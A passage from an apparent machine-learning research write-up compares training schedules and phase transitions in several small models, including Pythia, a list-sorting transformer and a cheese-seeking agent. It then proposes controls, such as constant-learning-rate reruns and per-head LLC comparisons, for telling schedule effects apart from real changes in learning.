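| Pythia, 70 to 410 million weights | Warmup over 1,430 steps, then cosine decay, Adam | Induction between steps 512 and 1,000 | Five suites. In separate small networks: learning rate, batch size and data | Change of behaviour. Warmup probably affects the timing |
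| List-sorting transformer | 0.001, no schedule described, Adam | Sorting within about 100 steps, division of numbers later | Weight decay, normalization, number of heads, data, three seeds | Change of internal method, which depends on the data |
| Cheese-seeking agent | Constant 5 × 10⁻⁵, Adam | First to second phase at about 600 to 1,600 steps for α = 0.4 | Two task settings, 14 or 15 seeds for each combination | Change of behaviour. Schedule ruled out, Adam's averages not tested |

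A rerun would be most informative for the regression transformer. Training it at a constant learning rate would show whether its normalization weights still shrink and whether the LLC estimate still falls. Decaying the learning rate from copies of the existing checkpoints around steps 40,000, 126,000, 250,000 and 320,000 would take less compute, but would not show whether the high learning rate had caused the weights to shrink.

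Comparing parts of a network at the same checkpoint provides another control. George Wang and colleagues, whose work Elliott and colleagues summarize, estimated LLCs for separate parts of a transformer and used them to detect attention heads acquiring different roles. All heads in a checkpoint are at the same point in the schedule, so if the estimate rises for one head and falls for another, the cause cannot be a learning-rate change that affects every head equally. A learning-rate change could still affect heads differently if their curvature or gradient noise differs, so even this comparison works best at a constant rate.
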